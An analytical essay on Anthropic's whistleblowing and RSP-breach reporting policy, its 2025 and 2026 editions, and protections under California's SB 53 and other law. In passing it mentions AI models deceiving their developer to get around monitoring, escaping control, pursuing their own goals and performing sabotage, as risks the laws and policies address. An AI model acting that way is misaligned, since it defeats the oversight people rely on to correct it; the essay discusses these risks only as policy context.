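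Anthropic has separate channels for some concerns that are not breaches. Its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, lists an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, alongside the anonymous line for RSP violations.

Staff can report anonymously through a hotline run by Navex, an outside company. Reports go by default to the RSO, and the policy also provides for a case manager. The people who read and judge the reports work for Anthropic. Transformer had criticised OpenAI for sending reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Anthropic avoided that conflict of interest, but the RSO's several roles still conflict with one another.

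The RSO also has discretion over whether to investigate, which seems to conflict with the RSP's promise to investigate every potential breach. The two texts may be compatible if the discretion only lets the RSO screen out complaints about matters the RSP does not cover. A short look at the facts might also count as an investigation. But if the RSO chose not to investigate a report of a possible breach, that decision would appear to break the RSP.

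Discretion also matters when assessing Anthropic's answer to FLI about independence. The RSO can open an investigation without asking anyone, but an employee worried about executives needs to know whether someone other than an executive can require one.

Reports about the RSO's own behaviour go to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She sits on the Board, so this satisfies the RSP's requirement for a way to escalate such reports to "one or more members" of the Board. Readers on LessWrong had objected to this arrangement in July 2024, and Hatfield-Dodds had said he would suggest adding another director as a recipient. Either Anthropic decided against this or the suggestion went no further. In December 2025, an employee who distrusted both the RSO and the Amodeis still had no one else to report to under the policy.

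The RSO gives the Board "periodic" updates about reports, which could mean quarterly or once a year. The RSP, which remained in force, was stricter and required prompt notice of any breach that posed material risk.

Finally, Anthropic promised to "measure and verify compliance to this policy" through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews, but it did not explain what it would measure. A count of reports would be easy to produce but would reveal little by itself, because a low number can mean either few breaches or little trust in the channel. A better measure would be the share of reporters who choose to remain anonymous, which AIWI treats as a sign of how much staff trust the system.

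### Protection from retaliation

The policy protects people who act in good faith, even if their report turns out to be wrong. Anthropic confirmed to Future of Life Institute that its policy did not require certainty that a violation had occurred. An engineer who reports a missing evaluation and then learns that another team had run it is still protected. Someone who knowingly makes a false report, such as an employee who invents a breach to damage a rival, is not.

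Protected activities include reporting a suspected breach, refusing to take part in one, and helping with an investigation. Protection for refusing may be the most useful, because it applies before any harm has happened. If a manager asks an employee to sign off on a test that nobody ran, the employee can decline, and the policy should protect them even if they never file a report. Protection for helping an investigation covers colleagues, who may hold records that prove the reporter right and might otherwise be reluctant to share them. The policy describes these activities as legally protected, but how far the law protects them depends on laws outside the document.

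The policy defines retaliation as any adverse treatment of an employee for doing one of these things, and lists forms it can take. A broad definition is helpful because an employer can usually punish people without dismissing them. At an AI company, a manager could leave a researcher out of the next major project, or move them to a team with little access to computing power, and describe either as an ordinary staffing decision. The definition covers such treatment if the report was the reason for it, though that is difficult to prove.

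Anyone who retaliates faces discipline. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to a manager or to the People team, Anthropic's human resources department. The choice matters because the manager is often the person retaliating. An employee who reported anonymously must normally reveal that they made the report in order to complain of retaliation. The accused manager can also say they didn't know who had reported, and the hotline's anonymity makes this more believable.

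Anthropic told FLI that its policy contained defined penalties for retaliation and a documented procedure for investigating claims of it. In its question, FLI gave examples of what such a procedure might include, such as named investigators, deadlines, standards of evidence and a right of appeal. Anthropic did not have to specify which of these its procedure included.

Good whistleblowing systems also look for retaliation without waiting for a complaint. In its July scoring, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies kept watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation ended. All seven AI companies scored 0, while the ISO standard scored 8. This monitoring would suit Anthropic, because a staffing decision six months after a report looks innocent unless somebody compares the dates. Anthropic could do it only for reporters whose identity it knows.

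### One report, from submission to closure

Suppose that in December 2025 an engineer who fine-tunes models suspects the company has skipped a required evaluation. Version 2.2 of the RSP required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one, meaning that either its effective compute had grown fourfold or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The engineer counts eight months of improvements since the last assessment and finds no sign of a new one.

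Part of deciding whether this is a breach is simple, because the six months are calendar time. But the RSP set only a loose deadline for finishing the testing and the decision that follows, "ideally" within "about a month". Eight months is late by any ordinary reading, though an executive might argue that the testing is under way and just slow. The RSO or the chief executive would settle any real ambiguity.

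The engineer's one good piece of evidence is that they have seen no summary of a Capability Report. Each comprehensive assessment that clears a model leads to such a report, and Anthropic had promised to share summaries with staff who hold regular clearance, as the engineer does. Either nobody did the assessment, or somebody did it without circulating the summary, which would be a smaller breach of a different clause.

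The engineer files an anonymous report through the hotline, describing the model, the dates and the missing summary. If the hotline works like the outside platform that Hatfield-Dodds described in 2024, the engineer can log in later to answer questions. The report goes to the RSO, Jared Kaplan. The RSP set no deadline for acknowledging it. If two weeks pass without a reply, the engineer cannot tell whether the case manager is collecting documents or nobody has opened the report.

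Kaplan must now decide whether to investigate. He and the chief executive make the final decision on every Capability Report, so he would know at once whether one existed. If somebody had just forgotten to circulate a summary, he could settle the matter in an afternoon.

But suppose the assessment is missing because Kaplan himself had concluded that the recent improvements were too small to count. The report would then be about his decision, although the engineer could not have known this when choosing where to send it. If Kaplan regards the decision as a judgment call on interpretation and not as "conduct", he may see no reason to pass the report to Daniela Amodei. The RSP did not require him to step aside from a case about his own decision.

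The RSP did not specify who would carry out an investigation or how long it could take. The most likely witnesses are the people who run evaluations, who may include the engineer. An investigator who asks six people about one model will probably learn who is worried about it. The protection for those who help an investigation covers all six, but only the engineer has to decide whether to pretend the matter is new to them.

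If the investigator finds that nobody ran the assessment, the report is substantiated, and Anthropic must correct the breach and document what it did. The natural correction is to run the assessment at once. The RSP did not specify whether the company should restrict the model in the meantime, or whether anyone had to tell the engineer the result.

Kaplan must next decide how soon to inform the Board. A breach that poses material risk requires prompt notice, while one that adds minimal risk can wait for the quarterly summary. A skipped evaluation is hard to classify because its purpose was to find out how risky the model was. A cautious RSO would treat the risk as material until the results came in, but a less cautious one could point out that earlier models had passed and wait for the summary. Nobody had to tell the LTBT about the breach in either case.

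The case can then close. If Kaplan instead closed it without investigating, the engineer would have no right of appeal under the RSP. The engineer could file a new report about how Kaplan handled the first one, and that report should go to Amodei because it would concern Kaplan's conduct. The case might also become public one day, since Anthropic promised to release information about internal reports, but it set no date for doing so.

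### How outsiders judged the policy

AIWI welcomed the publication on 18 December. It said Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The comparison with OpenAI is fair, though AIWI's own campaign had also put pressure on Anthropic, and California had passed a law on AI whistleblowers in September. AIWI also praised Anthropic as the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its internal system. It said Anthropic would be the first AI company to reach Level 2 if it published the results. AIWI noted that Anthropic had already shared some information about use of the channel informally, in a review with METR.

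After its first reading, the group wanted to know how the RSP policy fitted with the unpublished policies on other misconduct, what the legal basis was for calling internal reports protected, and how far the policy covered research partners and the extended workforce. The first question probably matters most to staff, because reporting routes and protections could differ between policies.

AIWI also explained why employees should care about the details. It said that 75% of successful cases at the American securities regulator in 2021 came from people who had first raised the matter inside their company, as did 95% of the retaliation cases the regulator had documented. A high share of retaliation cases is to be expected, because most people report internally first and an employer can rarely punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. But most of the danger still lies in the internal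 channel, so vague terms there are harmful.

AIWI promised a detailed evaluation of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, using a framework from Transparency International. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Its published ratings measure how much the companies disclose, so Anthropic's improved rating does not mean AIWI judged the protections to be good.

In the Future of Life Institute's next assessment, *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, the highest grade of the nine companies. OpenAI got a C. Three of the grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing: how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. The fourth is the company's legal structure, which for Anthropic includes the LTBT. The B is therefore only a rough guide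 to the reporting policy. It is a still rougher guide to the December edition, because Anthropic had published a revised version before FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

The panel told Meta to strengthen its protections for whistleblowers, because a reasonable written policy counted for less when the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. None of the panel's main recommendations to Anthropic concerned whistleblowing. Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no public report of a whistleblower or of retaliation at Anthropic since the previous summer. That is mildly reassuring, but a company that mishandled anonymous reports without the public learning of it would have the same record.

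Publishing the policy may also have influenced OpenAI, which updated its own policy on whistleblower complaints in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* said the update followed similar steps by Anthropic and might pressure other AI companies to do the same.

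## What the law adds from January 2026

Since 1 January 2026, some Anthropic staff have had legal protections that the company cannot withdraw, though it can rewrite its own reporting policy, including the promise not to punish people who use it. The protections come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), a law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI signed in September 2025. SB 53 protects reports of certain dangers and of breaches of SB 53 itself, but it does not mention the RSP. An employee with evidence of an RSP breach therefore has to work out whether that evidence also shows one of those dangers or a breach of SB 53.

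### Who has protection, and for telling whom

The strongest protections are for "covered employees", whom the California Legislature defined as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The definition clearly includes someone who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons and excludes a recruiter. An engineer who trains models but has no formal responsibility for risk may or may not be covered.

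SB 53's whistleblower protections also leave out contractors, though Anthropic has said that its own policy protects them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum penalty for companies from $10 million to $1 million.

A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Responsible Scaling Officer should fit the last category. A journalist fits none of these categories, and a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust probably doesn't either. Employees still have ordinary duties of confidentiality despite the RSP's promise about non-disparagement clauses.

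The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either a breach of SB 53's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition is more precise than the RSP's, and it includes harm far smaller than the threats to human existence that the RSP gives as an example.

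Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older and more general law, still protects other employees who report violations of the law. A recruiter could rely on it to report that Anthropic had broken SB 53, but not to report a danger that broke no law.

### The internal process

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. This applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic treats itself as one of them.

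The company must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing, but the law's wording does not forbid it from doing so.

The table compares these duties with what Anthropic had promised, in the December 2025 edition of its reporting policy and in the RSP, when SB 53 took effect.

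| | SB 53 | Anthropic's promises, 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees | Employees and directors; apparently also research partners and evaluators |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, through the Navex hotline |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | No interval set in the RSP |
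| Information for directors | Reports and responses, at least quarterly | "Periodic" updates; prompt notice of breaches that pose material risk |
| Reports about senior people | No duty to share them with the accused officer or director | Reports about the RSO go to the president |
| Response to retaliation | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Discipline for whoever retaliates |

It is unclear from public documents whether the anonymous line for RSP breaches is also the process SB 53 requires. In July 2026, Anthropic still described that line as "specifically for reporting potential violations" of its RSP commitments, and it was the only one of three safety channels that the company described as anonymous. The line may accept other reports too. AIWI noted that Anthropic leaves other violations of law to unpublished policies, and the required process may be in one of those. An unpublished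 process would not necessarily breach the law, which requires the company to notify covered employees of their rights but not to publish the process.

Anthropic's policy goes further than SB 53 requires in one respect, because it protects good-faith reports even when they turn out to be wrong. SB 53 lets a covered employee use the internal process on a good-faith belief, but it bans retaliation only if the employee also had reasonable cause. Someone who sincerely but carelessly misread a test result could therefore use the process and have no claim under SB 53 if a manager punished them for it.

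*California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises these provisions overall but credits them with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. The reminders are probably more useful than they sound, since an employee who has never heard the term "covered employee" is unlikely to check whether they are one.

### What a court can do about retaliation

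A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the report, more likely than not, contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report.

Who bears the burden of proof matters because an employer can usually give another reason for its actions. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. They argue that almost no one could prove that the dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 makes such cases easier to prove, but only when the concern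 involves a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, and hers may have involved neither.

A judge can also act before the case is decided, for example by ordering the company to keep the employee in their job. To get such an order, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order, though the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. SB 53 sets no damages, but remedies under other state laws remain available. For complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* gives a general deadline of one year from the retaliation.

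### Why there are two documents

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The developer largely decides what the framework contains. If it breaks the framework, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue. This is a fairly modest way to regulate, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research institute, found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

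When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited the RSP as an example of a practice that the law would formalise. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. If Anthropic had used the RSP as its framework under the law, every breach of the RSP would have become a breach of state law. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and not expand it to cover every obligation.

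The documents also cover different risks. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation, as well as chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. GovAI noted that version 3.0 of the RSP had dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. Staff who skipped a promised test of a model's hacking ability might well break the compliance framework without breaking the RSP. SB 53 would then cover a complaint about the skipped test, but the RSP reporting policy would not.

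Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, considers the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes this criticism and reports that Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The defence has some merit, because a company that faced a penalty for breaking any voluntary promise would probably make fewer of them. But the arrangement leaves staff without legal protection for reporting breaches of promises that appear only in the RSP. If Calvin is right about internal deployments, some of those promises concern internally deployed models, which outsiders are least able to observe.

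Anthropic can rewrite the compliance framework too. After a material change, it must publish the new text and its justification within 30 days. The company can therefore still drop a commitment, but it would be hard to do so secretly.

### Three cases

The RSP requires Anthropic to maintain filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, for example. If someone switches them off for a group of ordinary customers and nobody turns them back on, the lapse breaches the RSP, and it also breaches the compliance framework if that promises the same filters. A covered employee could then report the lapse to the RSO or the Attorney General with the protection of SB 53, and a salesperson who noticed it could rely on section 1102.5. It would help either of them to cite the compliance framework, because someone who had read only the RSP might later struggle to show that they had reason to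 believe Anthropic had broken the law.

An employee who reports a breach of the RSP alone may have less legal protection. Under version 3.4, the Board and the LTBT must both approve a Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers already create. If the chief executive and the RSO went ahead without that approval, that would be one of the most serious possible breaches of the RSP. But SB 53 has no rule about the LTBT's approval, and the compliance framework may well not have one either. In that case, an employee who reported the breach would depend mainly on Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

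SB 53 may still protect an employee if Anthropic lies about a breach that is not itself illegal. The law forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic published the Risk Report and falsely claimed that the trustees had approved it, the claim could be illegal even though the missing approval was not. The employee could then report the false claim with legal protection. The ban helps less if the company says nothing about the approval. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had proposed a similar ban on lying about compliance with a framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. SB 53's ban is broader because it also covers statements about managing catastrophic risk in general.

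A bolder argument is that the RSP is itself a "frontier AI framework". SB 53 defines the term broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the RSP arguably fits. Anthropic could reply that it has designated another document for this purpose and has consistently called the RSP voluntary. The argument appears to be untested, and an employee would be unwise to risk their job by relying on it.

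The last case is a lawful decision that an employee believes is dangerous. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described roughly this situation in an open letter in June 2024. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. SB 53 partly fills this gap. For example, a biologist on Anthropic's evaluation team might think a new model could help a small group start an epidemic, while the executives judge the safeguards adequate and release the model. There may be no breach of the RSP to report, but the biologist is still a covered employee and can report a specific and substantial danger if the test results give reasonable cause to believe in one.

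A colleague in finance who had seen the same results would not be a covered employee under SB 53, and section 1102.5 would not protect a report of a lawful release. SB 53 also would not easily cover the biologist's more general worry that AI research was accelerating too fast for anyone to manage, because that worry is not about a single incident of the kinds the law lists.

### Going to the government

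Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy protected staff who went to outsiders when internal channels had failed. Under SB 53, a covered employee can skip internal channels and report directly to the Attorney General, including through the state's existing whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority.

SB 53 also bars Anthropic from making or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, even if the information is confidential. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor or journalist cannot obtain it with a records request. The Attorney General may forward it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not specify how many internal documents an employee may copy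 to support a report. Taking the one test summary that shows the problem would presumably be easier to defend than taking a folder of unrelated research.

In 2024, Zac Hatfield-Dodds saw little reason for a government to involve itself in a private organisation's voluntary commitments. California can now penalise Anthropic for breaking safety commitments it chose to write into its compliance framework, but not for breaking commitments that appear only in the RSP. One reader replied to Hatfield-Dodds that it would be more useful to have a channel for worries about serious AI risks, whether or not a company had broken its commitments, but doubted that existing whistleblower offices had staff who understood such risks. Covered employees now have something close to that channel, though the Attorney General's office may also lack staff with that expertise.

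From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This information will not cover reports that stay inside a company, and it might not show which developer a report concerned.

### Outside California

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are part of California's Labor Code, so it is less certain that they cover Anthropic staff who work elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on advanced AI signed in December 2025, was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027, so it adds nothing yet for the company's staff there.

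The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover such reports from 2 August 2026 and should then protect Anthropic staff who work in member states. A breach of the RSP would qualify only if it also broke the AI Act.

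As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed an AI whistleblower law. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen existing proposals. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of three broader AI bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

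Federal legislation could also take protections away, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthropic's position is ambiguous. In a policy proposal, Anthropic argued that Congress should not override state law without creating a rigorous federal system at least as strong as the one Anthropic recommends. But the company also circulated a draft bill that, according to Mowshowitz, would have overridden a great deal of state law and was not clearly better than passing no bill.

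## The rewritten channels of February 2026

When a breach concerns only the RSP, staff depend mainly on Anthropic's promises, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February and changed much of what counts as a breach. The same month, Anthropic gave staff a new edition of its reporting policy, which it published on 24 March. Anthropic wrote in its update log that the new edition expanded the reporting channels, let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, and aligned the policy with version 3.0.

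### What staff can still report

The old RSP tied safeguards to what a model could do. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and the company could not put them in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". An employee who saw such a model running with no interim measures would have had a clear breach to report. Version 3.0 keeps the existing ASL-3 protections but turns most of the stronger safeguards for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will argue for these recommendations but cannot commit to following them alone.

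On security against insiders, for example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can dramatically accelerate research, even malicious employees with the fullest access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This is much stricter than the standard Greenblatt criticised in 2025, which left out insiders with access to the weights. But because it is only a recommendation, an engineer who discovers that a colleague could steal a model still has no breach to report, unless the company has claimed in a Risk Report to have a protection that does not exist.

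Version 3.0 also dropped a commitment that was becoming more relevant. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and needed more subjective judgments than it would like. Someone on the evaluation team who believed the model had crossed it could have argued that the affirmative case was overdue, although Anthropic did publish a report on the model's sabotage risk. GovAI notes that a similar "strong argument" is now among the recommendations to the industry.

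The loss is smaller than it looks, because the old duties had an exception. GovAI points out that Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Executives could have invoked that exception in response to a report about missing safeguards, but they would have had to do so fairly openly, because the company had also promised to press the US government for regulation in that event.

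Some of the old ambitions remain as goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but missing a goal is not in itself noncompliance. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security, and Anthropic said in April that it had launched them. If it had not, an employee could still have complained on the company's general forum for safety suggestions.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the goals will still have force because people who miss them will face embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He calls it an open question whether these pressures will work as well as the old commitments. They would be of little use to an employee who thinks the leaders themselves have given up on a goal.

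The status of some goals is less clear once Anthropic judges that its models have met the research-acceleration threshold. For that threshold, it writes that it "will" complete the moonshot projects and keep central logs of all critical AI development, among other things, but it also calls the Roadmap's goals "not hard commitments". GovAI describes this part of the RSP as a commitment to pursue the goals. If that is right, an employee would have to show that work on a goal had stopped, not just that it was late.

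Even the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections is open to dispute. It appears in a table of the company's plans, which according to a footnote are an overview of commitments made elsewhere, not "any separate or additional plans". The closest commitment elsewhere in the RSP lets Anthropic depart from the safeguards in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. GovAI treats the ASL-3 promise as binding, and that is the natural reading of "we will maintain", but an investigator who wanted to find no breach could cite the footnote.

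Version 3.0 also created new duties, many of which require Anthropic to publish something. Staff can report a missing Risk Report, or a missing analysis of a single model that was due between Risk Reports. When a model is used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic "determining" that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public. The determination has no deadline, so executives can delay the analysis by delaying the determination. In April, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* (2026) argued that one such analysis was late. The argument depends partly on what it means to "publicly deploy" a model, a phrase that version 3.4 still does not define.

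The 30-day duty has become narrower. In version 3.0, it covered any internal model that Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and chemical or biological risks could also trigger it. By version 3.4, it covered only risks from misalignment (a model pursuing the wrong goals) and automated research. The automatic rule about autonomous research now appears only in the section on what Risk Reports must cover. A researcher who learned the rule in March could therefore report something in August that was no longer a breach.

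A poor analysis is harder to report than a missing one. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the text of the RSP forces Risk Reports or Roadmaps to be good. He expects outsiders to compare what different companies publish, and thinks this will put pressure on the companies. An employee could still report that a Risk Report left out required evaluation results, but whether a report is superficial is a matter of opinion.

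Anthropic expects staff to watch for excessive redaction. It must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model beyond the research-acceleration threshold and the public version hides too much for a reader to judge the risk. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that many employees would see the full report and could raise concerns about redactions. All staff with regular clearance were then supposed to receive it. Since July 2026, the company has been required to share the full report with only 200 staff, because some of its contents are highly sensitive and the company is growing. Other staff with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version, so they may not know what is missing from the public one.

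Some critics regarded version 3.0 itself as a broken promise. A commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company, and that outsiders should hold it to the thresholds. Staff who had believed the same could not have reported the rewrite as noncompliance, because the RSP had always allowed the company to revise it. They could only have reported a procedural fault, such as a missing Board vote.

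In his defence of the rewrite, Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old RSP to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other conclusion could have forced the company to pause. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. If he is right about the pressure, executives may now find it easier to accept a report that a model is more dangerous than the company thought. But accepting it also commits the company to less. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it kept, and the RSP requires only "appropriate and proportional" correction of a substantiated breach.

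### The new edition beside the old one

Version 3.0 also rewrote the RSP's clause on reporting, and the new wording has stayed the same through version 3.4. Staff may now give their names or stay anonymous. Anthropic must offer them a choice of recipients and investigate reports promptly. The company dropped its earlier promise to release information about internal reports from time to time, and now says only that it "may" give public notice of a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

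The reporting policy changed in more detail:

| | December 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to report | Navex hotline | Email or the hotline, with a Slack route planned |
| Who receives a report | The RSO, or the president if it concerns the RSO's behaviour | The RSO by default, or another recipient whom the reporter chooses |
| Who manages the case | A case manager | The Integrity and Compliance team |
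| Investigation | At the RSO's discretion | Required, and promptly |
| Managers who learn of a concern | No duty known | Must escalate it |
| Checks on the channel | General promise of monitoring and reviews | Includes testing of the hotline |
| Questions short of a report | No route known | Informal outreach to the RSO or another senior leader |

The duty to investigate is probably the most valuable change, because it makes the reporting policy consistent with the RSP. But the RSP does not define "promptly", and someone must still decide whether a complaint is about the RSP. If a researcher writes that a release was reckless, whoever sorts the report could reasonably treat it as either a breach or a disagreement with the executives.

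The Integrity and Compliance team now does that sorting, runs the hotline, and tracks each report until it is closed. This makes it harder for one person to let a report lapse. If the RSO does nothing about a complaint for a month, the case stays open on the team's list. How much the team can do about it will depend on whom it answers to and how willing it is to press a co-founder of the company.

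The RSO still influences the outcome under the new arrangement, because the RSO makes the judgment calls on what the RSP means. Karnofsky's account suggests that the RSO may often have already been involved in the decision at issue. He writes that the RSO is "looped in" on the many decisions across the company that may affect how well its filters resist attack. Karnofsky advised teams on how to meet the ASL-3 commitments while reporting to the RSO. An investigator who needed an expert reading of those commitments would naturally turn to the RSO or one of the RSO's advisers, even if the report had gone to someone else.

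Managers must now escalate concerns. This helps employees who tell their manager about a problem and assume that they have reported it, because previously the concern might have gone no further. The duty works only if the manager recognises a possible breach, and an engineer who says "we never reran the tests on this version" may sound as if they are complaining about a schedule. The duty is least reliable when the manager caused the problem.

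Testing the hotline is a modest but sensible addition, because a channel that few people use can break without anyone noticing until someone tries to make a serious complaint. A test can show that a message arrives and that someone replies, but not how executives would treat a real accusation against one of them.

The email and Slack routes should make reporting feel more ordinary. Hatfield-Dodds wrote in 2024 that he would in practice raise a concern on Slack, and a recognised Slack route could make such a post a formal report that someone has to investigate. Until Anthropic introduces it, a Slack post may not have the same effect as a message to the hotline.

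### Asking without reporting

Informal outreach is a conversation with the RSO or another senior leader about a possible breach. It does not count as a report, and it does not trigger an investigation unless someone then files a report.

There is a good case for allowing it, because staff often do not know what the RSP requires. Karnofsky describes confusion inside the company about the ASL-3 security standard. Some people believed it was meant to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, while others thought it required less. An engineer in the first group might have seen a breach that a colleague did not. A short conversation could have clarified the rule without an investigation into people who had done nothing wrong.

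Asking the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) works less well when the answer is unsatisfying. Suppose that in August 2026 a researcher has spent two months working with an internal model that seems much better at sabotage than any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public. The company has published nothing about the model, so the researcher asks the RSO whether anyone has made the determination that starts the 30-day deadline. If the RSO explains that the evaluations found no significant increase in risk, and shows the results, the matter may be over. If the RSO replies that the company is still thinking about it, the researcher has learned that the deadline may not have started and that nobody seems to be rushing to make the determination.

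At that point the company has no duty to act further. Under version 2.2, the conversation alone might have created one, because Anthropic had promised to investigate every potential breach whether or not anyone reported it. From version 3.0 on, the duty begins "when we receive a report". The Board's regular updates also cover reports, so the directors may never hear that the researcher asked.

The conversation has drawbacks for the researcher too. If an anonymous report about the same model arrives a week later, the RSO will have a good idea who sent it. It is also unclear how far the researcher is protected before filing a report. Anthropic promises in the RSP to protect "reporters" from retaliation, and someone who has only asked a question may not count as one. SB 53 may help if the researcher is a covered employee, since its protection does not depend on whether the company calls the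 conversation a report.

A rule would fix much of this if it required the RSO or senior leader to record each inquiry, ask whether the employee wants it treated as a report, and pass it to the Integrity and Compliance team if a breach seems possible. Employees would still get quick answers, but a leader could not end the matter just by giving one. As things stand, a worried employee would do better to file a report first and ask questions through the hotline, which should allow an anonymous exchange if it works like the platform Hatfield-Dodds described.

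### Where anonymity ends

The policy guarantees anonymity only for the hotline. An email normally shows who sent it, and a Slack message would too unless Anthropic builds the planned route differently. Anthropic says "confidentiality protections" cover its channels for safety concerns, but confidentiality is weaker than anonymity because the recipient knows the employee's name and promises to be careful with it.

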